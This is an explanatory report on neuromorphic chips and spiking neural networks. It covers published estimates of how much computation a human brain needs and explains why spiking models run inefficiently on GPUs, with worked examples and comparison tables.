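# Neuromorphic chips, spiking neural networks and the hardware demands of brain-like AI

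## Spiking neurons, GPUs and neuromorphic chips

A neuromorphic chip is a computer chip organised partly like a brain. It usually keeps its memory beside its computing units, and it works only when signals arrive. Many such chips run spiking neural networks (SNNs), whose units keep an internal state over time and send brief pulses to one another, roughly as nerve cells do. Nearly all of today's AI consists of conventional neural networks (ANNs), whose units pass on numbers. These run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), massively parallel processors that are fastest at multiplying large tables of numbers. Interest in the brain-like alternative comes mainly from concern about energy use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single leading GPU of 2025 can draw 1,000.

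### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Neurons are the brain's main signalling cells. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) describes how they work. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches that receive signals (dendrites) and one long projection that carries signals away (the axon). Pumps in its membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms different inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. When that voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, is about 100 millivolts, according to Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021) in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons from Deep Learning*, and in most neurons whether it occurs matters far more than its exact shape.

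The spike travels down the axon to its endings, each of which meets another cell at a junction called a synapse. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and open channels in the receiving neuron, raising or lowering that neuron's voltage. Researchers often summarise the size of this effect in one number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, and these changes are part of how brains learn. Spiking models usually leave out the brain's other ways of signalling, such as direct electrical contacts between cells and chemicals that diffuse through whole regions.

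The standard count of neurons in a human brain is 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculated that such a small sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five female brains, using the same method, suggests 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. Arguments about hardware mostly depend on factors of ten, so 86 billion is precise enough. Each neuron has roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, which makes 10^14 to 10^15 in all.

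How often neurons fire is less certain, and it matters more. Some can exceed 100 spikes a second, but the average is far lower. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spike a second, chiefly because spikes use energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes a second per neuron, and that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Several of the experts Carlsmith interviewed assumed 1 to 10. Recordings from living brains may make the average look too high, since electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. If Carlsmith's range is right, only one neuron in 1,000 to 10,000 is firing in any given millisecond.

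According to Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, the brain runs on 20 watts, which covers perception, memory, thought and movement together. Eshraghian and colleagues give a range of 12 to 20 watts. At 20 watts, each neuron uses about a quarter of a nanowatt on average.

### The conventional unit and the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

A unit in a conventional network takes the numbers that the previous layer sends it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. A common choice of function replaces negative totals with zero. In symbols:

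output = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The unit keeps nothing afterwards, so the same inputs always produce the same output. (Recurrent networks, a conventional family with built-in memory, are an exception.)

The most common spiking unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Eshraghian and colleagues trace it to 1907, when the French physiologist Louis Lapicque applied currents of different strengths and durations to the nerve of a frog's leg and observed how long the leg took to twitch. Lapicque concluded that the nerve behaves roughly like a capacitor with a resistor across it. Charge builds up on the capacitor (the "integrate" in the name) and drains away through the resistor (the "leak"). The model adds a threshold. When the voltage crosses it, the neuron emits a spike and its voltage drops.

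Computers handle this in discrete time steps. Ottati, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *To Spike or Not To Spike*, write the update in its usual form:

v[t] = β · v[t−1] + input[t] − θ · s[t−1]

Here v is the neuron's voltage, or state, and β, between 0 and 1, is the share of the voltage that survives from one step to the next. For a membrane that loses its charge with a time constant of 10 milliseconds and is updated every millisecond, β is about 0.9. The threshold is θ, and the neuron's output s[t] is 1 if v[t] has reached θ and 0 otherwise. The last term therefore subtracts the threshold only in the step after a spike. The input is the sum of the weights of the synapses where a spike has just arrived. Because a spike is either there or not, the neuron can compute this input without multiplication.

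For example, a neuron with β = 0.9 and θ = 1 might start at zero and receive spikes from neuron A through a synapse of weight 0.6 and from neuron B through one of weight 0.3.

| Step | Spikes arriving | 0.9 × previous v | Input | Reset | New v | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | no |
| 2 | none | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | no |
| 3 | A and B | 0.486 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.386 | yes |
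| 4 | B | 1.247 | 0.3 | −1 | 0.547 | no |

The neuron's spike at step 3 depends on A's spike at step 1. Without A's spike, v would have reached only 0.9 and the neuron would not have spiked. A conventional unit with the same weights, no added constant and a function that replaces negative values with zero would output 0.6, 0, 0.9 and 0.3 over the four steps. Its third output would be 0.9 regardless of the earlier inputs.

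This memory places extra demands on the hardware. Ottati and colleagues point out that a circuit for the conventional unit needs access to two stores, one for inputs and one for weights. A circuit for the spiking unit needs a third, for the state, and has to write the new state back after each update. In return, it replaces most multiplications with additions and can skip every synapse at which no spike arrived. But a spiking network generally needs several time steps to produce one answer about a still image, while a conventional network needs a single pass.

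### What a GPU does well

A GPU is fast because it does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives the example of its 2020 A100, which has 108 processors working in parallel, with special circuits that multiply small blocks of a matrix, such as four by four, in one operation. The chip needs many more tasks than processors, because when one task is delayed it switches to another that is ready to run. Conventional neural networks suit this design well because a typical layer is one large matrix of weights, and running the layer means multiplying that matrix by the inputs.

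The weights themselves are stored in main memory, outside the processor chip. The A100 has 40 megabytes of cache on the chip and 80 gigabytes of main memory outside it, two thousand times as much. Main memory can hold more because DRAM, the standard type, needs only one transistor and a capacitor for each bit, while fast on-chip memory typically uses six transistors. Manufacturers make DRAM by a different process, so designers put most of the memory on separate chips, as close to the processor as they can. Google's rival chip, the TPU, has a similar layout. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes it as a core for matrix multiplication attached to a stack of fast memory.

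The separation means that every weight has to be moved to the processor before it can be used. Whether this slows the computation depends on how many times the processor uses each weight after fetching it. NVIDIA gives the example of a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which has about 4.2 million weights, or 8.4 megabytes at two bytes each. For a single input, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, or about one operation per byte fetched. NVIDIA's V100, the GPU in the example, could perform 139 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte from main memory, so this layer would leave over 99% of its arithmetic capacity unused.

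GPUs get around the memory limit by processing inputs together in batches. With 512 inputs in a batch, the GPU uses each weight 512 times per load from memory. It then performs 315 operations per byte, and arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed.

For a reference GPU of 2025, the B200 is a reasonable choice. NVIDIA (2025) lists it in the data sheet for its Blackwell generation with these figures, the matrix speeds here halved for reasons given below:

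| NVIDIA B200 | |
|---|---|
| Matrix arithmetic, 8-bit numbers | 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Matrix arithmetic, 16-bit numbers | 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Ordinary arithmetic, 32-bit numbers | 7.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s |
| Memory | 180 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.7 TB/s |
| Maximum power | 1,000 W |

FLOP/s are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second, and bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can move to or from memory each second. The data sheet's matrix speeds are twice as high because they apply when the chip can skip a regular pattern of zeros among the weights. NVIDIA specifies half those speeds for dense matrices. NVIDIA also rounds the bandwidth to 8 TB/s in some places, for example when it gives 64 TB/s for a machine with eight B200s. All of these figures are maximums, and real programs reach less.

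At 16 bits, the B200 can do about 290 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, roughly double the V100's figure, so it depends even more on reusing each weight. Reading its whole memory once takes about 23 milliseconds, however little arithmetic there is to do. A newer generation, Rubin, was already shipping to AI laboratories and cloud companies in late 2026. NVIDIA lists it with 288 GB of memory and 22 TB/s of bandwidth, nearly three times the B200's.

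### Neuromorphic computing and its origin

Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, define neuromorphic computing as a brain-inspired approach to designing hardware and algorithms that run artificial neural networks efficiently. This broad definition does not strictly require spikes. They see several advantages over ordinary AI chips. Memory and computation sit together, which avoids the traffic described above. Information travels as sparse events whose timing carries meaning. Learning can happen locally, at each connection, without sending error signals back through many layers, and the hardware can work on several timescales at once. They warn that these features "do not offer a magical solution". They concede that engineers could arrive at every one of them without looking at a brain, but expect copying what evolution has already found to be quicker.

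Neuromorphic engineering goes back to the late 1980s and the work of Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology. It started from the observation that a transistor operating below its switch-on voltage passes a tiny current that behaves much like the flow of charged atoms through a neuron's channels. A circuit of such transistors can therefore act like a neuron through its own physics, without digital arithmetic. In 1988 Mead and Misha Mahowald described a silicon model of the first stages of vision, and in 1990 Mead set out the wider programme in the article *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems*. The silicon retina that came out of this work led to the commercial event camera, in which each pixel sends a signal only when it detects a change in brightness.

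The word "neuromorphic" now covers much more than Mead's analogue circuits. Ottati and colleagues explain that many designers went digital because no two analogue transistors are quite alike, noise affects the results, and the software tools for designing analogue chips are poor. Some neuromorphic chips therefore do ordinary digital arithmetic but resemble the brain in their layout and in working only when a spike arrives.

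### From chips to the timing of AGI

The argument linking neuromorphic chips to AGI has three steps: brain-like models are too demanding for GPUs, neuromorphic chips would remove this obstacle, and the timing of AGI therefore depends on hardware. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at the level of a capable human.

*AHaH Computing* (2014) argues that conventional computers are too wasteful to make simulating a whole brain practical. A brain's connections change constantly, and a conventional computer has to move data between memory and processor for each change. Extrapolating from an IBM simulation of a billion neurons on 147,456 CPUs, the paper estimates that simulating a human-scale cortex in real time would take over 7 gigawatts. Because that estimate is based on CPUs, it does not apply to a GPU such as the B200, though the point about moving data might.

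Researchers differ in how confident they sound that neuromorphic chips could help close the efficiency gap between AI and the brain. Eshraghian and colleagues describe spiking networks as "poised to bridge this efficiency gap". Kudithipudi and colleagues are also hopeful, but they write that the field still awaits its "AlexNet moment". AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on just two GPUs, set off the deep learning boom in 2012.

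The starkest version of the argument about timing concerns superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, which is a higher bar than AGI. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) concludes that running a superintelligence on present semiconductors would take far more energy than humanity can supply, so it is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future, though possible in principle.

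GPUs' trouble with spiking models would delay AGI only if AGI has to be brain-like in this respect and can't be built with conventional networks. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are conventional networks that do not run on neuromorphic chips.

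## How much computation a brain-like system needs

Whether GPUs can handle brain-like models depends partly on how much arithmetic the models need. The published estimates for a whole human brain that Carlsmith collected range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations a second. The highest is Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 figure for tracking the behaviour of single molecules. Different guesses about synapse counts and firing rates explain perhaps five of the 31 orders of magnitude in that range. The rest comes from disagreement about how much of the biology a computer has to copy.

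Carlsmith asked how much computing power would be enough to do everything a human brain can do, given the right software. This is easier to estimate than the minimum needed, because a quite different method might do the same tasks with far less. The estimates assume that memory can supply data as fast as the processor can use it, which is often not true on a GPU.

### Counting spikes at synapses

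Carlsmith's main method multiplies the number of spikes arriving at synapses by the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that each arrival requires.

synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike = FLOP/s

Low end: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13

High end: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17

The amount of computation per spike is the least certain of these factors. One operation is enough if a spike only adds a weight to a voltage, as in the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, because most estimates of the information in a synapse's strength are about five bits or less.

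The upper figure of 100 operations per spike leaves room for complications. Channels at a real synapse open and close over milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 operations per spike to reproduce this. Learning also requires computation, perhaps three to five operations per update if synapses follow simple rules based on the activity at both ends. If the brain instead uses something like the gradient descent that trains conventional networks, learning would roughly double the computation needed to run the network. Carlsmith's best guess is that learning also fits within 100 operations per spike, but he counts it among the largest uncertainties.

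The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation normally updates every neuron at every time step, even when no input has arrived. At a thousand steps a second, these updates can take about as much computation as the synapses. Updating 10^11 neurons would take about 10^13 FLOP/s with units like those of a conventional neural network, updated every 10 milliseconds. It would take 10^15 with the Izhikevich model, a pair of equations that reproduces many firing patterns of real neurons, and 10^17 with the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the currents through different kinds of ion channel. Carlsmith suspects that the Hodgkin-Huxley model already includes more detail than the brain's abilities depend on.

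The estimates for synapses assume that the computer does nothing for a synapse until a spike arrives. If it instead processed every synapse once a millisecond, it would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one operation per synapse each time. That is at least a thousand times more computation. Carlsmith regards skipping the silent synapses as an engineering problem, which designers of neuromorphic chips set out to solve.

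Dendrites are the main reason to think that 10^17 FLOP/s might be too low. In a 2020 experiment that Carlsmith discusses, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained conventional neural networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed a seven-layer network that used about 2×10^10 FLOP/s, which comes to 2×10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain of such neurons. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors, a small network with one hidden layer was enough, so the difficulty seems to come from those receptors rather than from the neuron's general complexity.

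Carlsmith gives this result limited weight. A more thorough search might find a smaller network, and the experiment required very precise predictions of both voltage and spike timing. A neuron also can't necessarily do everything that the network predicting it can do, just as a hurricane can't be used as a supercomputer even though forecasting it may require one.

The method may also overestimate the computation needed. Carlsmith tried it on NVIDIA's V100, as if nobody knew how the chip worked. The V100 has about 2×10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second, so one operation per transistor per cycle gives 2×10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so counting transistors overestimates by a factor of about 200,000. Counting synapses might overestimate too, or it could underestimate if a model at that level turned out not to work at all.

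Carlsmith checked the range against three other methods:

- Scaling up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's detection of edges and motion takes 10^9 calculations a second, which gave 10^14 for the brain. Newer networks that predict the retina's spikes in detail scale up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s.
- Comparing the traffic between neurons with the traffic inside computers. The research group AI Impacts got 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s this way, a figure that Carlsmith reports without having vetted it.
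- Working out a ceiling from the brain's energy use and the laws of physics, discussed below.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform the brain's tasks, and puts the chance that they require more than 10^21 at under 10%. A single B200's rated speed exceeds 10^15 FLOP/s at either 8 or 16 bits. At 8 bits, reaching 10^17 would take about 22 B200s, and reaching 10^21 would take more than 200,000.

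### Dettmers's 10^21

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers reached that last figure by a different route in 2015, and took it as a reason to doubt that machines would overtake people this century. The calculation is:

8.6×10^10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) = 1.075×10^21 FLOP/s

| Factor | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| 8.6×10^10 | neurons in the brain |
| 200 | time steps per second |
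| 10,000 | synapses on each neuron |
| 5 | recent time steps in which a synapse's activity still matters |
| 5 × 50 | dendritic branches on each neuron |
| 5 | recent time steps in which a branch's activity still matters |

The first two factors give 1.72×10^13 neuron updates per second. The other factors give 62.5 million operations per update, because the formula pairs every synapse with every branch, and every recent moment at the synapse with every recent moment at the branch.

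Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, thinks it makes no sense to pair every synapse with every branch. Most synapses are far from any given branch, so a program has no reason to do a calculation for each pair. It can calculate the effect of each synapse, add up the effects on each branch, and then combine the branches. This takes 10,000 plus 250 operations per neuron, about 240 times fewer than the 10,000 times 250 that Dettmers counts.

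A program can also use less computation to account for time. If it keeps a running state for each neuron, as the leaky integrate-and-fire model does with its voltage, Dettmers's 5 × 5 combinations of past moments shrink to about one. At any given moment, most synapses have also received no spike for hundreds of milliseconds, which saves roughly another factor of ten. Byrnes estimates a total reduction of about 50,000 times, which would lower the figure from 10^21 to 2×10^16 FLOP/s. Byrnes asked readers not to treat the result as an estimate of its own, since the argument only shows that 10^21 is too high.

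The objection to multiplying synapses by branches looks decisive. Dendrites are shaped like trees, and signals on one branch mostly merge with many others before reaching another branch. Dario Amodei, who advised on Carlsmith's report and now runs Anthropic, made a related point in it: a tree can't have more junctions than inputs, which limits how much extra calculation it can add. Updating all 250 branches at every step would add 250 simple operations, or a few thousand if each were more complicated, whereas Dettmers counts 62.5 million. A defender of the 10^21 figure would need another reason, such as the seven-layer network result.

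Dettmers considered 10^21 too low because it leaves out processes such as changes in gene expression. Byrnes doubts that a computer would need to copy these processes.

### Simulating neurons or rewriting their algorithm

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) distinguishes simulating the brain's neurons from working out what they compute and programming that directly. It compares these to two ways a laptop can multiply numbers. The laptop can multiply them directly, or it can simulate a pocket calculator transistor by transistor and have the simulated calculator multiply them, which gives the same answer but takes many times longer. Video game emulators show a similar difference. A programmer who wanted a perfect imitation of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 console that ran at about 3 megahertz, struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. Rougher imitations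 had played the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's estimate and lowers it. He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15, because the higher count treats too many neurons like the large, richly connected ones in the cortex. That gives 10^13 to 10^14 spike arrivals a second. He considers one operation per arrival enough, and would reduce the total by perhaps another factor of 100 because the algorithm could be programmed directly, though he gives this number "without justification". He ends with 10^14 FLOP/s as "a very conservative upper bound", roughly the rated speed of one RTX 4090, a gaming GPU from 2022. His estimate is for a system that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, a higher bar than AGI as defined here, after its developers had spent about three years making it efficient.

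The estimate is already at or below 10^14 without the unexplained factor of 100, so that factor matters less than the assumption that somebody will learn what the neurons compute. Biologists have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations, and lack of computing power didn't seem to be the main obstacle.

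Byrnes also argues that the brain stores surprisingly little. He estimates that at least a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of information found in a language model, such as vocabulary, grammar and facts. He guesses that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, would compress to about 100 gigabytes and contains a hundred times more of this information than any person knows. A tenth of the cortex would then hold about one gigabyte, or 10^10 bits, and the whole cortex 10^11 bits. With 10^14 synapses, each would hold a thousandth of a bit on average. Byrnes's explanation is that synapses calculate as well as store information, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses.

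The memory estimate is less certain than the one for computation. In 2024 Byrnes raised it to 10^12 bits after a reader brought up Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Another reader objected that the argument assumes without proof that a language model of 2022 already stored everything human-level language requires. Byrnes later accepted that a learner may also need far more memory than its finished knowledge takes up. A gaming GPU could hold 10^11 bits, but storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would fill more than 500 B200s.

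### The dense-matrix objection

A commenter under Byrnes's post argued that his comparison with the RTX 4090 fails because the GPU reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies dense matrices. The brain's connections are sparse. Within a patch of cortex, the commenter estimated, at most one in ten of the possible connections exists, so a dense matrix holding 10^14 real synapses would need at least 10^15 entries, most of them zero. The GPU would also have to work through the whole matrix perhaps 100 times a second, whether or not anything had fired:

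10^15 entries × 100 updates per second = 10^17 FLOP/s

That is a thousand times Byrnes's figure, for the same synapses. The commenter added that memory bandwidth would be a further limit.

Byrnes's answer depends on his memory estimate. If the brain's knowledge compresses to 10^11 bits, a program doesn't have to store the synapses. The commenter replied that compression increases the computation needed. A compact network such as GPT-3 uses nearly all of its weights for every word, while a larger, sparser one can skip most of its connections each time. On this view, the brain uses more synapses so that it needs less computation.

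Byrnes and the commenter tried to settle this by comparing GPT-3 with the language areas of the brain. Byrnes assumed that these areas make up a tenth of the cortex and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds. At 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole cortex, that comes to 3×10^12 operations. Running GPT-3 forwards and backwards once takes about 3×10^11, so the brain seemed to use ten times more. The commenter estimated closer to 8×10^11 for GPT-3 and between 3×10^11 and 3×10^12 for the brain, which makes them about equal, and thought that the brain's real advantage was learning from far less text. These inputs are too rough for the comparison to show whether the brain's sparse layout saves computation.

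The objection is sound for anyone who wants to run a sparse spiking model on a GPU as dense matrices. It is weaker against Byrnes, who proposes to run something else. Even 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times more than he allows, would take only about 22 B200 GPUs.

### The Landauer limit and the brain's efficiency

Physics sets a minimum energy for some kinds of computation. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 3×10^-21 joules at body temperature, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7×10^21 bits a second. (Sandberg, whom Carlsmith cites, got 1.6×10^22 by using a smaller value for the limit.) If the brain performed Dettmers's 10^21 operations a second, it could erase only six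 or seven bits per operation, even if it used all its energy for erasure. Carlsmith thinks the FLOP/s a computer would need are unlikely to exceed the bound set by this limit, but doesn't consider that bound airtight.

In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell uses the same physics to argue that the brain is close to the best that any machine of its size could do. The Landauer limit applies only to a bit that switches infinitely slowly or comes out wrong half the time. A reliable bit takes up to about 1 electronvolt, roughly fifty times the limit. Cannell treats a wire or an axon as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each using that much energy to pass on a bit. This gives about 10^-13 joules per bit per millimetre, which matches the wires on real chips well. By Cannell's estimates, the brain has about a million kilometres of wiring carrying 10 bits a second, so signalling alone needs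 about 1 watt.

Cannell makes a similar calculation for synapses. He treats each one as an analogue multiplier with a precision of about 8 bits, which needs around 100,000 charged particles to keep noise from swamping the result. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, the brain's synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt. Since he takes the brain's actual consumption to be about 10 watts, he concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

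If Cannell is right, chips can't become much more efficient than the brain, and the efficient ones will have to keep memory and computation together, as the brain does. He calculates that a GPU that fetched 10^15 bits of weights from memory 3 centimetres away, 100 times a second, would use 300 kilowatts just to move them. The brain uses its weights where they are stored and sends only the neurons' signals over such distances.

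Simon Laughlin and colleagues put the brain much further from the limit, estimating in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Much of the difference between their estimate and Cannell's comes from how they define the minimum. Laughlin's is about kT per bit, while Cannell's already includes the brain's wire lengths, reliable signals and 8-bit synapses. A different design might work with shorter wires or less precise synapses, and Cannell treats the efficiency of the wiring layout as a separate question.

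The power estimate for wiring also depends on how much information an axon carries. A neuron that fires once a second can carry about 11 bits a second if the receiving cells can detect the timing of a spike to the millisecond. At 0.1 spikes a second, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, it can carry only about 1.5 bits a second. The wiring would then need closer to 0.15 watts than 1 watt, and the brain would look correspondingly less efficient.

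In a footnote to his 2023 post, Byrnes answered a similar argument that Anthony Aguirre had made on the forecasting site Metaculus. An axon uses energy in proportion to its length, even though it only moves a bit from one place to another, without erasing anything. A typical spike in the cortex releases 10^10 to 10^11 times kT, and Byrnes doubts that this energy goes to millions of unavoidable operations. Cannell would reply that any practical wire wastes energy in this way. If so, energy use is a poor guide to how much computing the brain does.

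Byrnes also questions whether efficiency matters much. A chip that used a thousand times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is cheap for one AGI, but a billion of them would draw 20 terawatts, about as much power as humanity now uses from all energy sources.

### Which disagreements are about the brain

Estimates of 10^13 and 10^21 FLOP/s differ mostly because neuroscientists have not settled how often neurons fire, how precise their timing has to be, what dendrites add and how synapses learn. Experiments could help answer some of these questions. For example, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed training a single cortical neuron to recognise handwritten digits, and Carlsmith agrees that success at such tasks would be strong evidence for the high estimates.

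The dispute between Byrnes and Dettmers is about engineering, because they could agree on every fact about dendrites and still disagree about how a program should calculate their effects. How much computation it takes to run sparse connections as dense matrices is also an engineering question, as is most of what divides Cannell from his critics. Whether anyone can program the brain's algorithm directly is a question for both neuroscience and engineering, since neuroscientists would have to find the algorithm before engineers could write it efficiently.

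| Estimate | Level of biological detail | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | The brain's algorithm, programmed directly, with no simulated neurons | 10^14 at most |
| Carlsmith, low end | One addition for each spike at a synapse | 10^13 |
| Carlsmith, best guess | Not tied to one level; an Izhikevich model of every neuron comes to about the same | 10^15 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 100 operations per spike, or a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron | 10^17 |
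| Commenter under Byrnes's post | Simple synapses, run as dense matrices 100 times a second | 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, without skipping | Simple synapses, each updated every millisecond | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Dettmers | Every synapse paired with every dendritic branch, over several time steps | 10^21 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled up by Carlsmith | A seven-layer network for each neuron | 2×10^21 |
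| Sandberg and Bostrom, most detailed | The behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

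## Why models with many brain-like parts run slowly on GPUs

GPUs need large dense matrices and large batches to run at their rated speed, and brain-like models rarely provide either. At that speed, about 22 B200s could reach 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain, but they would usually run a brain-like model more slowly.

Most simulations of spiking networks advance in steps of about a millisecond. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) describes how a neuromorphic chip with many small processors carries out each step. A processor goes through the spikes that arrived during the previous step, looks up their target neurons, and adds the synaptic weights to those neurons' inputs. Then it updates all its neurons and sends a message for each one that fires. A GPU has to do much the same work, but its hardware is poorly suited to nearly every part of it.

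### Steps that have to run in order

A neuron's voltage depends on its voltage one step earlier, so a GPU can't calculate step 500 before it has finished step 499. Within a step it can update many neurons at once, but a small network doesn't have enough of them to keep the GPU's hundred-plus processors busy. A large network does, but to run in real time it must complete a thousand steps every second, and in the one millisecond available for each step, a B200 can read only 7.7 GB, about 4% of its memory.

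Image recognition has the same overhead on a smaller scale. In *Collapse or Preserve*, Qin (2026) studied spiking networks built from convolutions, which slide one small set of weights across an image. Each layer normally needs a separate convolution for every time step, so a five-layer network that classified hand gestures over 16 steps needed 80 convolutions, compared with five for a conventional network with the same layers processing a single image.

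Some of this waiting is avoidable. If a neuron never reset, its update would be v[t] = β · v[t−1] + input[t], and two updates in a row would combine into one:

v[t] = β² · v[t−2] + β · input[t−1] + input[t]

A GPU can combine steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and get through 1,000 steps in about ten rounds. The reset prevents this because it depends on whether the voltage reached the threshold along the way. *Bullet Trains* (2026) applies this pairwise method to input spikes with exact arrival times. To work around the reset, the program processes a chunk of input spikes together as if the neuron had stayed silent. If the neuron fired, the program discards its results after that moment and resumes from there.

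At brain-like firing rates, the waste should be small, since a neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses receives roughly that many spikes for each one it sends. But the program needs the input spikes in advance. In a network with feedback, a neuron's output changes its own later inputs, so a chunk can't safely last longer than a spike takes to travel around the loop.

### Sparse spikes on hardware for dense matrices

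A spiking network ought to save work by ignoring its silent neurons. GPUs make this hard because they process numbers in groups, typically of 32, and apply the same instruction to the whole group. The GPU saves time only if all 32 values are zero. When neurons fire independently and a share ρ of them fire in each step, the share of groups that it can skip is:

(1 − ρ)^32

At a spike rate of 10%, about 3.4% of the groups can be skipped. Skipping them all would make the program at most 1.04 times faster, and Qin calculates that checking for them would take more time than this saves.

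Qin also tried five ways of speeding up a spiking layer on the GPU of Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip, and compared each with an ordinary dense convolution.

| Method | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Process only what changed since the last step | 1.28 times faster | The gain came from handling steps together; the changes had more non-zero values than the spikes did |
| Fetch only the weights that active inputs need | Slower | Scattered memory access defeated the cache |
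| Compile the operations together | 1.4 times faster | The gain had nothing to do with sparsity |
| Remove matrix rows that contain only zeros | Slower | About 15% of rows qualified in the first layer and almost none in deeper ones |
| Write special GPU programs by hand | Over 100 times slower | They could not match the manufacturer's matrix routines |

The last result reflects the years of work behind the manufacturer's routines more than it reflects any property of spikes. Qin connects it to the "hardware lottery", the tendency of ideas to succeed when they happen to suit existing chips. The five tests were also narrow, since they all used one small layer on one chip.

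The calculation about groups of 32 also depends heavily on the spike rate. Qin assumed 10%, but if Carlsmith's range is right, at most about one brain neuron in 1,000 fires in a given millisecond. At that rate, 97% of groups would be silent, and a GPU could skip them.

At low spike rates, a GPU still has to find the few weights that matter, which are scattered through memory. NVIDIA's GPUs read main memory in blocks of 32 bytes and work best when they need the whole block. CPUs have a similar problem. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) identifies gathering the weights for each spike as the main source of inefficiency when CPUs run spiking networks. Its remedy is a small addition to an ordinary processor, so fixing this weakness may not require a new kind of chip.

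### The roofline model and the neuron's state

Programmers often use the roofline model to work out whether arithmetic or memory limits a program. Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha (2026), in *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2*, describe it as a lower bound on running time:

time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ peak speed) and (bytes moved ÷ bandwidth)

Turned around, it gives an upper limit on speed:

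speed ≤ the smaller of (peak speed) and (operations per byte × bandwidth)

On a graph, this limit rises with the number of operations per byte until it reaches the chip's peak speed and goes flat, which gives the model its name. On the B200, it goes flat at about 290 operations per byte for 16-bit matrix arithmetic and at about 10 for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which neuron updates use.

A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron falls far to the left of both corners. To update one, the GPU reads the old voltage and the input and writes the new voltage. These three values are 32 bits each, so the update moves 12 bytes. It takes about four operations: a multiplication, an addition, a subtraction and a comparison with the threshold. At one operation for every three bytes, a B200 can do about 2.6 × 10^12 operations a second, which is 3% of its speed for ordinary arithmetic and 0.1% of its speed for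 16-bit matrices.

Conventional units avoid most of this memory traffic because they have no voltages to save. The GPU can apply each unit's simple function to its total input while that number is still on the chip. A small spiking network can also avoid it by keeping its voltages in the cache between steps. The A100's 40-megabyte cache could hold the voltages of 10 million neurons if it held nothing else.

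### Many kinds of component

The brain has several hundred types of neuron, according to *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023). These types differ in shape, in ion channels and possibly in how their synapses learn. Regions such as the cortex, cerebellum and hippocampus also connect their neuron types in different patterns.

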